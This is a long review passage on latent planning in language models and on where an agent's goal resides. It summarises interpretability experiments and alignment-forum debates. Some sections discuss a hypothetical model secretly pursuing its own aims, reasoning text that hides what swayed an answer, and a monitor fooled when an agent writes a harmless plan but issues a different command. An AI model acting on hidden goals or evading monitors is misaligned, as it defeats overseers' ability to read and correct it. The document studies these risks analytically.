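Current agents succeed at much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models complete about half of tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. These are largely software tasks with checkable answers. AI has also proved theorems that had been open for decades. Li and colleagues mention OpenAI's 2026 proof that smooth flows can break down, or "blow up", under the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. This was among the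 most famous open problems in mathematics.

Such results can't come from choosing steps without regard to the outcome. If a task requires 50 decisions with two options each, and only one sequence works, random choice will succeed about once in $10^{15}$ attempts. Choosing whichever step seems sensible at the time does far better, but only if such steps tend to lead to the goal. For that to happen, some process in the system, or in how people built it, must have favoured certain steps because they lead to the desired result.

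With software, much of this process can happen outside the model call that picks the next action. A person may have written a specification that divides up the work. The agent can learn from a failed test what to fix next, so a long series of sensible repairs can reach the goal with little foresight. Training has also rewarded habits that led to working programs in thousands of earlier tasks. The 27 hours measure how long the work takes a person, which can be very different from how far ahead the agent has to plan. A day of independent small fixes may require less planning than the five-day report.

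Nobody could have put the finished proof of a new theorem into the prompt or the training data. The same starting assumptions also lead to endless true statements that don't help prove it, so the search must have been guided toward the theorem at some point. But the guidance could have come from the model's reasoning text, its internal computation, mathematicians who suggested an approach, or a program that rejected thousands of failed attempts, and the finished proof would look the same in each case.

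Researchers could narrow down what the planning depends on by removing one part at a time. Deleting the plan from SWE-agent's instructions, for example, showed that Devstral-small kept to the same workflow without it. For a 27-hour task, they would have to compare runs with and without each of reasoning text, test results, repeated attempts and human hints. A drop in success would show that a part matters, but not necessarily that the planning depends on it. An agent may need reasoning text, for instance, just to keep track of what it has done.

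## Signs of planning inside the model

Latent planning doesn't appear in the text a model writes, so researchers have to look for it in the model's activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token. They have found clear backchaining in a tiny model trained only on path-finding. In general language models, they have found some planning a few words ahead, but it varies a lot between models.

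### Reading activations and changing them

Nearly all language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token has its own list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it:

$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} + A + M$$

Here $h_{\text{before}}$ and $h_{\text{after}}$ are a token's list before and after one layer. The term $A$ comes from attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens, and $M$ comes from a part of the layer that works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's list into probabilities for the next token.

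A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict something from a language model's activations, such as the word that will end the next line. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain the information, but the language model may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far ahead, but writing even numbers takes no planning.

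Researchers test whether the information affects the output by changing the model's activations. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. If the output changes accordingly, those activations influence it. Researchers can also set a pattern of activations to zero, or steer the model by adding a pattern that wasn't there.

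### A small transformer that works back from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees. The input lists the connections of a 16-node tree, then the goal and the root, and the model has to write the path from the root to the goal. It wrote the entire path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. The model can't write any reasoning, so it has to work out each node in one pass through its layers.

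A smaller tree has the connections 7→3, 7→12, 3→9, 3→5, 12→4, 12→8, 4→1 and 4→6. The root is 7 and the goal is 6. The first step could go to 3 or 12, and the labels don't show which is right.

| Layer | What its attention head does | Chain at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the start of each connection to the token for its end, and the goal to the last token | 6 |
| 2 | Finds the connection that ends at 6 and copies its start | 6, 4 |
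| 3 | Does the same for 4 | 6, 4, 12 |
| 4 | Does the same for 12 | 6, 4, 12, 7 |

The chain has reached the root, so the model can output 12, the node just below the root. To choose the node after 12, it starts again from the goal. This is the simplest form of regression search, because every node in a tree has exactly one predecessor.

The evidence for this is unusually strong. If the head in layer 3 writes the node two steps above the goal, swapping its output between any two trees with the same node in that position should not affect the model's performance. Brinkmann and colleagues made such swaps at each layer, and the model performed almost as well as before on paths of up to five steps.

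This method can cover at most five steps because the model has six layers and uses the first to set up the search. For longer paths, the model builds several chains in parallel and stores the extra ones at tokens that have no other use, such as commas. One chain might run from the goal G up to C and B, while a comma holds another from B up to E and A. Both contain B, so the model can join them and move several steps up the tree at once. Patching the extra chains made no difference for paths of up to four steps and almost none for five, but it made a large difference for longer paths.

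If the chains still don't reach far enough, the last two layers favour children of the current node that have children of their own, since a dead end is unlikely to be on a long path. So the same model can work backwards on short problems and use this heuristic on long ones, and its output looks the same in both cases.

The analysis covered only inputs that list the connections from the bottom of the tree to the top. The model also had separate tokens for the start and end of each connection, which makes the lookup easier. It was trained only on this problem and had to solve it without writing down any intermediate work. Training on ordinary text puts much less pressure on a language model to develop such a procedure.

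### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming is a natural test of planning in general language models, because only the last word of a line has to rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes couplets. They used a second model to break down Haiku's activations into features, patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept such as a word or a sound.

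One prompt included the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed both features at the line break and boosted one for "green", the last word changed. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect.

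The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead. This is a short form of backchaining, in which the model works back from the last word to a phrase that can lead to it.

In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and Haiku ended the line with it 70% of the time. After a line about moonlight, for example, Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". This shows that Haiku can build a line towards a word it is given, but it doesn't measure how often Haiku chooses one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned, or their method may have missed the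 plan.

### Planning an article and planning a line

Hanna and Ameisen turned this case into a definition of latent planning. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular word or concept at least two tokens later (forward planning), and to write words that lead up to that word or concept and make it fit (backward planning). Suppose a model completing "The capital of Texas" already represents "Austin" at the word "Texas". This might well cause it to write "Austin" later, but it would write "is" in between anyway, so there is no backward planning.

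Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Models can make such errors even when they get the answer right. In a similar task with numbers, models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

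Setting the features for words like "accountant" to zero made "an" less likely. Boosting them to five times their strength made "an" much more likely in cases where a model had failed. Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct, presumably because "a" is the default and needs no plan. To test whether the features promoted "an" directly, the researchers boosted them again while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of the original effect had passed through other features that prepare the article.

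In couplets, by contrast, the 14-billion-parameter model seemed to write most of the second line without regard to the rhyme. It rhymed about 60% of the time, and when Hanna and Ameisen steered it towards a new rhyme at the end of the first line, it produced that rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme didn't lead to it any better than the original words did. Near the end of the second line, the model used the first line to find the rhyme. In a few cases it prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night".

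Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a cheaper method and reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and steered them with the difference between two averages:

$$s = 1.5\,\left(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{new}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{old}}\right)$$

For example, $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{new}}$ could be the average activation at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{old}}$ the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". Adding $s$ at just one token changed the rhyme of the next line in every model, though less reliably in the models that were worst at rhyming.

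To test for backward planning, researchers removed the first line of a rhyming couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. If the second line was written to lead to a particular rhyme, the model should often choose a word with that rhyme even without the first line. All the models did this more often than chance. Lines written while a model was steered towards a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as often as normal lines led to the original one. In another test, which used questions, steering a model from "eye" towards "heart" also changed "an" to "a" in all 23 models.

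The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Filling in the last word depends heavily on the few words before it, and both teams found that the rhyme mostly takes effect late in the line. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the effect to two attention heads, which usually made a difference only towards the end of the line. A model could pass their test by preparing only the last phrase, without planning the whole line.

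### Information that is present but unused

Another weakness of steering at the last word of the first line is that it changes which word the model has to rhyme with. A model that looks back only when it needs a rhyme would therefore respond the same way as one that planned from the start. The line break is a better place to look for evidence of planning, because a model must have moved information there before it writes the second line.

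Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested probes on three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the coming rhyme word from the line break, and did so much better than from a few tokens later. In ordinary text, similar probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on how common each word is.

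They then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. If the original line ended in "fright", for example, the replacement came from the same line ending in "fear". The table shows how often the second line took on the other rhyme when they replaced all layers at one token, in percent of 100 completions:

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
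| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

The first column is expected, since replacing the activations at every layer for a word is almost the same as replacing the word. In the second column, only Gemma-3-27B shows a clear effect. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B also had information about the rhyme at the line break, but replacing it there had almost no effect, and both models kept using the last word of the first line.

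In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves to the line break at around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. Patching only the path through these heads changed the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. These figures come from only five pairs of couplets. They also concern the rhyme's sound, so they don't show that Gemma had already chosen a word. Maar and colleagues likewise found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma2 9B, which makes it less likely that the result is due to chance. Size alone can't explain the difference between models, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

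### How far ahead the signal reaches

Agents often write long reasoning before they act. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the rest of such reasoning from the model's activations at each point. They used 12 sets of questions and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that they had trained on the tasks.

In one task, the model had to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. It counted the digits one by one in its reasoning. With one digit left to count, the smaller model's probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51, which is about chance. After the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97. The pattern was nearly the same for Qwen3-32B.

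This shows only that the model didn't know the result in advance, although Xu and colleagues take it as evidence of a short planning horizon. A model can have a plan without knowing the result, just as someone can plan a vote count without knowing who won. Their other tests provide better evidence about the plan itself. With five guesses per token, the probes for the smaller model predicted the next two tokens correctly more than half the time at any point in the reasoning. Accuracy fell for later tokens, except in tasks where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. The probes also mostly failed to predict how long the reasoning would be. They did well on digit counting, but there the length depends on the length of the input, which the model already has.

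On common-sense and knowledge questions, the probes often detected the answer within the first few tokens. This early signal was less accurate than the answer the model gave when it had to respond without reasoning, so it looks more like an initial guess than a worked-out solution.

A task can also force a model to look further ahead. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small transformers on different tasks and compared the activations before the answer with those at each later token. They compressed both into a limited set of codes and measured the mutual information between them:

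$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This measure is zero if the codes are independent, and it grows the more one code reveals about the other. For sentences from an artificial grammar, it dropped to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens, but in a path-finding task it stayed high. On short paths with two nodes between the start and the goal, the early activations revealed more about the second node than about the first. A model that works backwards would be expected to show this pattern, but the second node may also just be easier to predict.

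Each of these problems had two correct paths and a decoy. When a model wrote one correct path, its earlier activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the other correct path as with the decoy on short problems, and 1.45 times as much on long ones (with ordinary training). So the models kept some trace of a solution they didn't use. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues made no interventions, so it is unclear whether this trace affects anything.

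The models that look ahead in these path-finding tasks had to answer immediately, while the models in Xu and colleagues' tests could write out each step. A model that can do this has little need to plan the steps internally first, so a short planning horizon during reasoning may reflect the availability of text more than what the model could do without it.

### An agent with a key and a door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the system most like the agents in this report. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, moved through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. At each step, it saw the whole grid as text, reasoned briefly and chose one of four directions. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference, so the model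 wasn't just favouring certain directions.

Some grids contained a key:

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Locked door on the way to the goal | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short paths, key on one of them | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths without a key | 75.5% | – |

The context window already contained the subgoal of fetching the key and its place in the order. The instructions said "You must pick up the key before you can open the door" and told the agent to go to the key first if a door was in the way. The agent could therefore fetch the key without backchaining, that is, without reasoning from the goal back to the open door and then to the key. It still had to notice the door and find its way to the key, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal.

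The grids without a door are more revealing, because a search backwards from the goal would never reach the key. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it, though some would have done so by chance. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, that habit would help it when there is a door, so a perfect score there could come from either habit or planning.

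The agent did much worse when fog hid parts of the grid. It went back and forth and walked towards dead ends it had already seen, and even the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking did this. The reasoning text was almost entirely about the next step from the current position.

The researchers also trained probes on the fully visible grids. Before the agent began to reason, a probe could reconstruct what was in each square with about 75% accuracy on 11 by 11 grids. On average, it placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions, but it often missed walls. An average of 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one, so the agent may have been heading for the goal using an imprecise internal map. Some of these moves probably fit the reconstructed grid by chance, since two of the four directions often lead closer to the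 goal in an open grid.

Another probe predicted up to ten of the agent's next moves at once. It could not use its guess for one move to predict the next, which made it harder for the probe to do the planning itself. The best version predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning text and 66.5% afterwards. For sequences of five or more moves, however, it was more accurate before the reasoning text, when it got the first five right in 7.3% of cases, the first six in 5.0% and the first seven in 3.8%.

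The probe gets all five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so 0.1% of the time, so the activations do contain something about the route, but random guessing is easy to beat because routes often continue in the same direction for several squares.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the overall route to the next move. A simpler possibility is that the model can reread what it has written about the route, so the activations just before the action no longer have to contain the later moves.

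It is unclear whether the agent uses these plans. The researchers moved the agent or the goal to a different square and patched activations from one version of the grid into the other. Replacing a single layer never changed the action in 456 attempts, although they had read the maps and plans from single layers. Replacing all layers at once did change it, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at those just before the action. Replacing every layer where the grid is described is close to showing the model a different grid, as with the last word of a rhyming line. The information evidently affects the action, but the experiment doesn't show that the five-move plans do.

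### From a line of verse to days of work

None of these studies followed a plan over anything close to the length of a long agent run. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-32B averaged more than 7,000 tokens of reasoning per question, and a long agent run contains many such stretches with tool results in between. The studies also used models well behind the best ones of late 2026. Planning an article clearly improved with size in the Qwen family, so current models may well plan further ahead, but the Llama result is a reason not to assume that the trend continues.

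Latent plans are also hard to keep for days, because a token's activations are available only while that token is in the context window. If a plan formed on day one and the scaffold has since replaced that day's text with a summary, the model has to work out the plan again from the summary.

For the five-day report, researchers could run the agent without a task list or written reasoning on two versions of the data office's web page, one listing the approval time as three days and the other as an hour. Just before the first action, they could copy activations from the one-hour run into the three-day run. If the agent then starts with the outline instead of the request, the delay influenced its choice. But a habit of dealing with slow approvals first would produce the same result.

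To show backchaining, researchers would have to find the intermediate subgoals inside the model, as Brinkmann and colleagues did with the nodes of a tree. One such subgoal is to have the data by the end of day three. If changing only that deadline to day four inside the model made the agent willing to spend day one on the outline, the agent would be using the subgoal to decide what to do first.

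## Whether the goal is in the text, in the model or in the whole system

People disagree about whether an agent's goal is in the stored text, in the model, or only in the system as a whole, because the same information can be in both the text and the model. For example, the scaffold puts a deadline in the context window for every call. If changing the model's internal representation of that deadline changed the agent's first action, researchers would have found part of the goal in the network too. The disagreement mixes up the question of what determines the outcome the agent works towards with the question of what finds the steps that lead there.

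### Why new and difficult tasks seem to need a represented outcome

Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, consider tasks on the scale of curing cancer or building the first atomic bomb. Only a tiny share of the possible sequences of actions would succeed. Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. People can specify such a task only by its outcome, because nobody knows the steps yet.
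2. The obstacles are varied, and nobody can predict them all.
3. No system can hold a ready-made strategy for every possible obstacle, so it has to work out strategies as obstacles appear.
4. A new strategy is successful only if it still leads to the outcome, so the system needs some way of recognising actions that lead there.

They conclude that the AI must contain some description of the outcome. They give two reasons for the third premise. Preparing every strategy in advance would take far more computation than working out the few that turn out to be needed, and prepared strategies don't help against a kind of obstacle nobody thought of.

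Gillen and Barnett also distinguish goals about outcomes from constraints on behaviour. If $A$ stands for the agent's early actions, $S$ for the later state of the world and $G$ for success, a goal about an outcome has the property

$$P(G \mid S, A) = P(G \mid S)$$

Some goals can be judged from the final state alone. "Deliver the report by the end of day five" is one of them, because if the report arrives on time, it doesn't matter what the agent did first. "Request the data before doing anything else" is a constraint, because anyone can check it on day one without knowing whether the report will arrive. In most scaffolds, the objective describes an outcome and much of the task list describes actions, so the objective still applies after something unexpected happens, even if the list no longer does.

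Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made a similar argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (So8res, 2023). He uses "wanting" in what he calls the behaviorist sense, in which an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A chess program that wins whatever its opponent does wants checkmate in this sense. Soares makes no claim about internal states. He expects success at long tasks to go together with wanting, because an agent that is diverted by each obstacle won't reliably reach a distant target.

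In an earlier comment quoted in the discussion of the post, Soares explained why nobody can write out the full plan for such work. A plan for a series of experiments has to cover every possible result. Ten experiments with three possible results each would require 59,049 branches, and a surprising result may require concepts that the planner didn't have. The practical alternative is to write "run the experiment and think about the result", but then something has to do the thinking.

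This doesn't imply that a single model call must contain the goal. Gillen and Barnett write that the description "need not necessarily be cleanly stored in one place". Suppose a scaffold keeps the objective in a file, one call proposes steps, a second call judges whether they lead to the objective, and the scaffold repeats both calls after every obstacle. That system meets all four premises, although no call lasts longer than a few minutes. The file alone isn't enough, because something has to recognise that requesting data on day one leads to a report on day five, and in this system only a model call can do that.

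The argument doesn't require backward reasoning, either, since forward reasoning also compares actions with a represented outcome. It concerns new and difficult work, not ordinary tasks like the five-day report. Gillen and Barnett write that models like GPT-4 may act as if they pursue outcomes in familiar situations, but that this behavior often fails when they meet new obstacles.

### Whether following a prompt counts as wanting

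Paul Christiano, one of the pioneers of training models from human feedback, objected to Soares's argument in the comments on the Alignment Forum. He wrote that a model good at finding actions that lead to X may be equally good at finding actions that lead to Y when somebody asks for Y. People can then change what the system wants by changing the prompt. Arguments that AI is dangerous depend on people being unable to do this, so Christiano thought Soares's conclusion seemed alarming only because the word "want" had two meanings.

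Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that a system that pursues an outcome given in its prompt does want that outcome, and that whether people can see and control what it wants is a separate question. This settles most of the argument about what "want" means, but it also means that success at long tasks doesn't by itself show that an AI has a goal of its own.

Soares made a second claim to cover that gap, that an AI may steer towards a different outcome from the one its developers trained it on or asked for. He used human evolution as an example. An observer of early humans might have thought they were trying to have as many descendants as possible, but later humans invented birth control. Soares acknowledged that he gave little argument for this claim.

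Several replies placed the goal outside the model. Soares had mentioned foreshadowing in a long series of books as something that AI did badly. Christiano answered that a writer can decide what will happen, note it down and write towards it. A written plan would let an AI do the same. In Ryan Greenblatt's example, a person trains an AI for a six-month project by rating each hour of its work on how useful it looks for the project. The AI might only be trying to earn good ratings, and the project could still succeed. Greenblatt compared this to a company where a manager who cares about the long run keeps redirecting an employee who doesn't.

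Another commenter expected most agency to come from scaffolds that prompt for it. They gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would write novels that did at least as well with readers as a randomly chosen novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, they gave an 85% chance that a model about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Someone objected that nearly the whole disagreement was about how to measure "tool-like", and that measuring it would require new science.

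Agents now complete far longer tasks than in 2023 and often find ways around obstacles, so many of them clearly want things in Soares's sense. Even in 2023, his critics accepted that prompted models could want things in this sense. People still disagree about whether changing the text always changes the agent's goal.

### Beliefs and desires as stored sentences

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that the goal is in the text. In their account, a language agent has files of sentences that work as its beliefs, desires and plans. Each sentence's role depends on when the program gives it to the model and for what purpose. For example, a sentence is a desire if the program includes it whenever it prompts the model for a plan. They don't insist that these are real mental states, since their argument only needs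 the agent to behave as though it had them.

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built. Each resident has a written backstory and a growing record of observations. The model rates how important each memory is, draws general conclusions from the record, and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking people for votes.

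Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this design eases three problems in making AI do what people intend:

| Problem | Example | How stored text should help |
|---|---|---|
| The reward doesn't match the intended goal | An agent rewarded for raising the underside of a red brick flipped it over instead of stacking it | People can write "put the red bricks on top of the blue ones" |
| The agent learns a different goal that fits the training situations | An agent trained to open chests, in a place with few keys, went on collecting keys when there were plenty | The agent can read that keys are only for opening chests |
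| Nobody can tell why the agent acts | A network contains vast numbers of values that don't individually correspond to anything recognisable | People can read the goal and the plan |

They illustrate the possible benefit with four probabilities that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had estimated. The first is that harmless AI will be much harder to build than AI that seeks power. The others are that some systems will meet inputs that make them seek power, that this will permanently disempower humanity, and that the result will be a catastrophe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third by ten and the second by two:

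$$0.4 \cdot 0.65 \cdot 0.4 \cdot 0.95 \approx 0.1 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 0.04 \cdot 0.325 \cdot 0.04 \cdot 0.95 \approx 0.0005$$

The risk falls from about 10% to 0.05%, or to 1.9% with milder reductions. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The first reduction assumes that people can set the agent's goal by writing it down, and the third assumes that they can find a dangerous goal by reading the files. If what is written doesn't govern what the agent does, these two large reductions are overestimates.

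### Text that doesn't mean what it says

A commenter on the forum version of the paper imagined a version of BabyAGI whose program stores the opposite of every task and reverses it before use. The list would contain "Do not write a poem" when the agent was about to write one. The two philosophers replied that the sentences don't need to have their ordinary meaning, as long as somebody who knows the program can translate them.

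The reply works for this example because the reversal is in code that people can read. It works less well when the difference between text and behaviour arises in the model. Agents that wrote their own plans followed them in fewer than half of the runs on three of the benchmarks described earlier, and people can't find the reason by reading the code. The meaning of a sentence can also change while its words stay the same. Seth Herd, a researcher who has studied how the brain makes decisions, gives the example of an agent that comes to believe that "person" includes some AI systems. A rule to protect people would then also cover those systems, which its author did not have in mind.

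The grid experiments of Arghal and colleagues resemble the example with the keys. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected a language agent to collect keys only when they help it open something, but the agent in these experiments sometimes fetched a key when there was no door. It left the key alone in most of those runs, so the written goal still influenced its behavior but wasn't the only influence.

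The paper also suggests adding rules such as "Do not harm humans" in plain language. Gillen and Barnett doubt that simple rules are enough when an AI searches creatively for ways to reach an outcome. An AI forbidden to make false statements can still mislead people by choosing which true ones to make. They think robust rules have to refer to outcomes, such as whether somebody ends up with false beliefs. Applying such rules takes judgment, which the model has to supply.

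Unfamiliar situations raise the same difficulty. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine an agent that mines the seabed, can't contact anyone, and discovers an intelligent form of life that the mining harms. They concede that the agent might dangerously keep mining, but answer that a person might too, and that the agent would probably still write down its reasons.

### A model with aims of its own

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider an advanced model, "GPT-10", that has developed its own goals. If asked to plan a Valentine's Day party, it might write a plan that secretly serves those goals. They think this unlikely for three reasons: nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, it has no information about how the agent's program works, and its weights don't change while it runs. To pursue a long plan, it would have to store the plan in the agent's memory, where people could read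 it.

A commenter disputed the first two reasons. If a prompt lists three failed attempts, each what the model would most likely have tried itself, the model can easily guess that a program is calling it in a loop. The model in a current agent hardly has to guess, because its instructions describe its tools and its context window contains the results of its actions.

The commenter also argued that a plan doesn't have to be stored if the model would produce it again at every call. This is the more serious objection, because the weights are the same each time, so a tendency in them can shape every call without leaving a note in memory. Devstral-small, for example, reproduces bugs without being asked to, which is harmless. An empty memory file doesn't rule out a hidden aim either, though such an aim would be much harder to maintain because the model would also have to keep it out of its visible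 reasoning.

Reasoning text can be misleading without any hidden aim. Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 could be swayed by a hint in the prompt and then justify their answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that agents wouldn't receive biased prompts, and that GPT-4 didn't make the same errors in their own tests with similar prompts. The first point is weak because an agent reads web pages, emails and its own earlier mistakes, and nobody checks all of these for bias. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also proposed having a second model grade every plan and block the dangerous ones, which helps only if the plan shows what the agent is going to do.

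### The step from a stated goal to a plan

A stored goal can accurately describe the agent's behaviour without explaining how the agent achieves the goal. A call to the model still has to work out "request the data today" from "Deliver the report by the end of day five". If the call that writes the plan does this, the file contains the result of planning that took place in the model.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the model does the practical reasoning and that its inner workings remain as hard to read as neurons. They argue that people are in the same position, since we explain somebody's trip to the shop by their wish for milk without knowing what their neurons did. The comparison supports using stored goals to explain and predict behaviour, but gives no reason to expect that the model can plan well.

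A commenter on the forum version asked how much of a person's beliefs and desires text can capture, since people also rely on whatever is encoded in their brains. The philosophers answered that human thought may itself be language-like, as some disputed theories hold. The answer is simpler for agents, because a model's weights also contain knowledge that nobody wrote into the files, for example that data offices are often slow. An agent that makes its request early may be relying on this knowledge, which a reader of the files wouldn't find.

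### How Herd revised his view

Herd reached a similar position in 2023. He expected developers to surround language models with memory, tools and a kind of executive function, the ability people have to direct their own thinking. The scaffold would repeat the user's goals to the model as often as necessary. Developers could write goals in plain language, including the goal of accepting correction, and people could read much of the agent's thinking. Herd considered this promising mainly because companies would build such systems anyway, so safety would cost them little extra. He also warned that the text could come to differ from the processing behind it, and that agents would soon write more than people could read.

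Herd's later *Seven sources of goals in LLM agents* is more cautious and treats the prompt as one of several competing sources of goals. A model also picks up goals from the human writing it learned to predict, and from later training, including reinforcement learning on its reasoning. It can arrive at further goals while reasoning, or reinterpret old ones as it learns. Herd notes that models have mostly followed their prompts and that later training had so far changed them only mildly. He sees this as a reason to hope that prompted goals will stay dominant, but not to rely on it. He proposes making agents better at noticing and rejecting unwanted goals in their own reasoning.

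One reply to Herd was that looking for goals in reasoning text often fails, because the model does much of its reasoning without writing it down, especially after reinforcement learning. Herd agreed that this adds complexity. The reply is also relevant to Paul Colognese's proposal to monitor the objectives of AutoGPT-like systems. In AutoGPT, a monitor could read the goals, the plan field and each command. If the plan field contained "copy the customer database", the monitor could stop the program before the command ran. But if the model wrote a harmless plan and then issued a different command, the monitor would have to infer what the command was for, because the plan would not state it.

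Others had said from the start that their views depended on how models were trained. Greenblatt wrote that his argument would no longer hold if reinforcement learning supplied most of an agent's ability, since the long-term steering would then come from something people hadn't designed. Kokotajlo expected that more capable models might stop writing down their real reasoning, and was already working on that case. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested that it might be safest to keep using a model like GPT-4 and improve its memory and tools instead. Developers have improved both, but they have also trained much stronger models, often with reinforcement learning. The paper's argument is therefore weaker for current agents than for those of 2023.

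### The goal as a property of the whole system

Greenblatt's comparison with a company suggests a third view, that the goal belongs to the whole system and it would be odd to ask which part contains it. A company can spend ten years building a railway even if nobody works there for all ten years and most employees think only about this week's tasks. The target may be in a contract, while the engineers have the skill and the managers keep the work going by asking every Monday what is late.

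In an agent, the objective is usually in the text, the ability to find steps is mostly in the model, and the persistence comes largely from the scaffold, which calls the model repeatedly with the objective in its context. Without the text, nothing directs the model to a particular task. A model that isn't capable enough can't work out the steps, and without the scaffold's loop the agent stops after one action. The people who wrote the task list or approve each step may also be part of the system.

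This view fits the represented-outcome argument well, because that argument concerns only what the whole system must be able to do. But everything an agent does depends on both its text and its model, so a view that claims only this predicts nothing. To be informative, this view must also predict that the effect of the text changes with the model, or vice versa.

There may also be no stable goal anywhere in the system. In *Position*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue that people shouldn't treat language-model agents as normal agents that can sustain coherent goals, because the agents inherit the unpredictability of the models inside them. In that case, an agent might pursue one outcome on Monday and another on Tuesday, given nearly the same text. The goal drift that Arike and colleagues measured in some models would be a milder case of this instability.

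### Swapping the text and the model

Researchers can test these views against each other by changing one part of the system at a time. For the five-day report, they could change only the text, change only the model, or delete the text partway through.

| Change | Goal in the text | Goal in the model | Goal in the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new objective: send the editor an outline by the end of day one | Starts with the outline | Still requests the data | Switches with some models, or only when the record contains little earlier work |
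| Same text, different model of similar ability | Works towards the same outcome | May work towards a different one | Depends on the pairing: one model needs only the objective, another also needs the task list |
| Objective and list deleted on day three | Doesn't start the analysis on day four | Starts the analysis anyway | Starts it only if files or emails allow the model to work out the task again |

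The objective and the list need separate tests. Suppose the objective stays the same, but somebody reorders the list so that the outline takes up day one and the request goes out on day two. An agent that follows the list's order will deliver a day late. An agent that notices the problem and sends the request first is choosing its steps by their outcome, which relies on both the written objective and the model's ability to connect it with the delay.

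Every version should also include an obstacle, to distinguish steering towards an outcome from carrying out instructions. For example, the data office could return the request after an hour because the form was out of date. An agent that steers towards the report will send the new form the same day, while one that has ticked off "request data access" and moved on will wait for data that never arrive.

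To measure whether the parts interact, researchers could run two models with and without the task list and compare how often each sends the request first. If $p$ is the share of runs in which it does, the interaction is

$$I = (p_{A,\text{list}} - p_{A,\text{none}}) - (p_{B,\text{list}} - p_{B,\text{none}})$$

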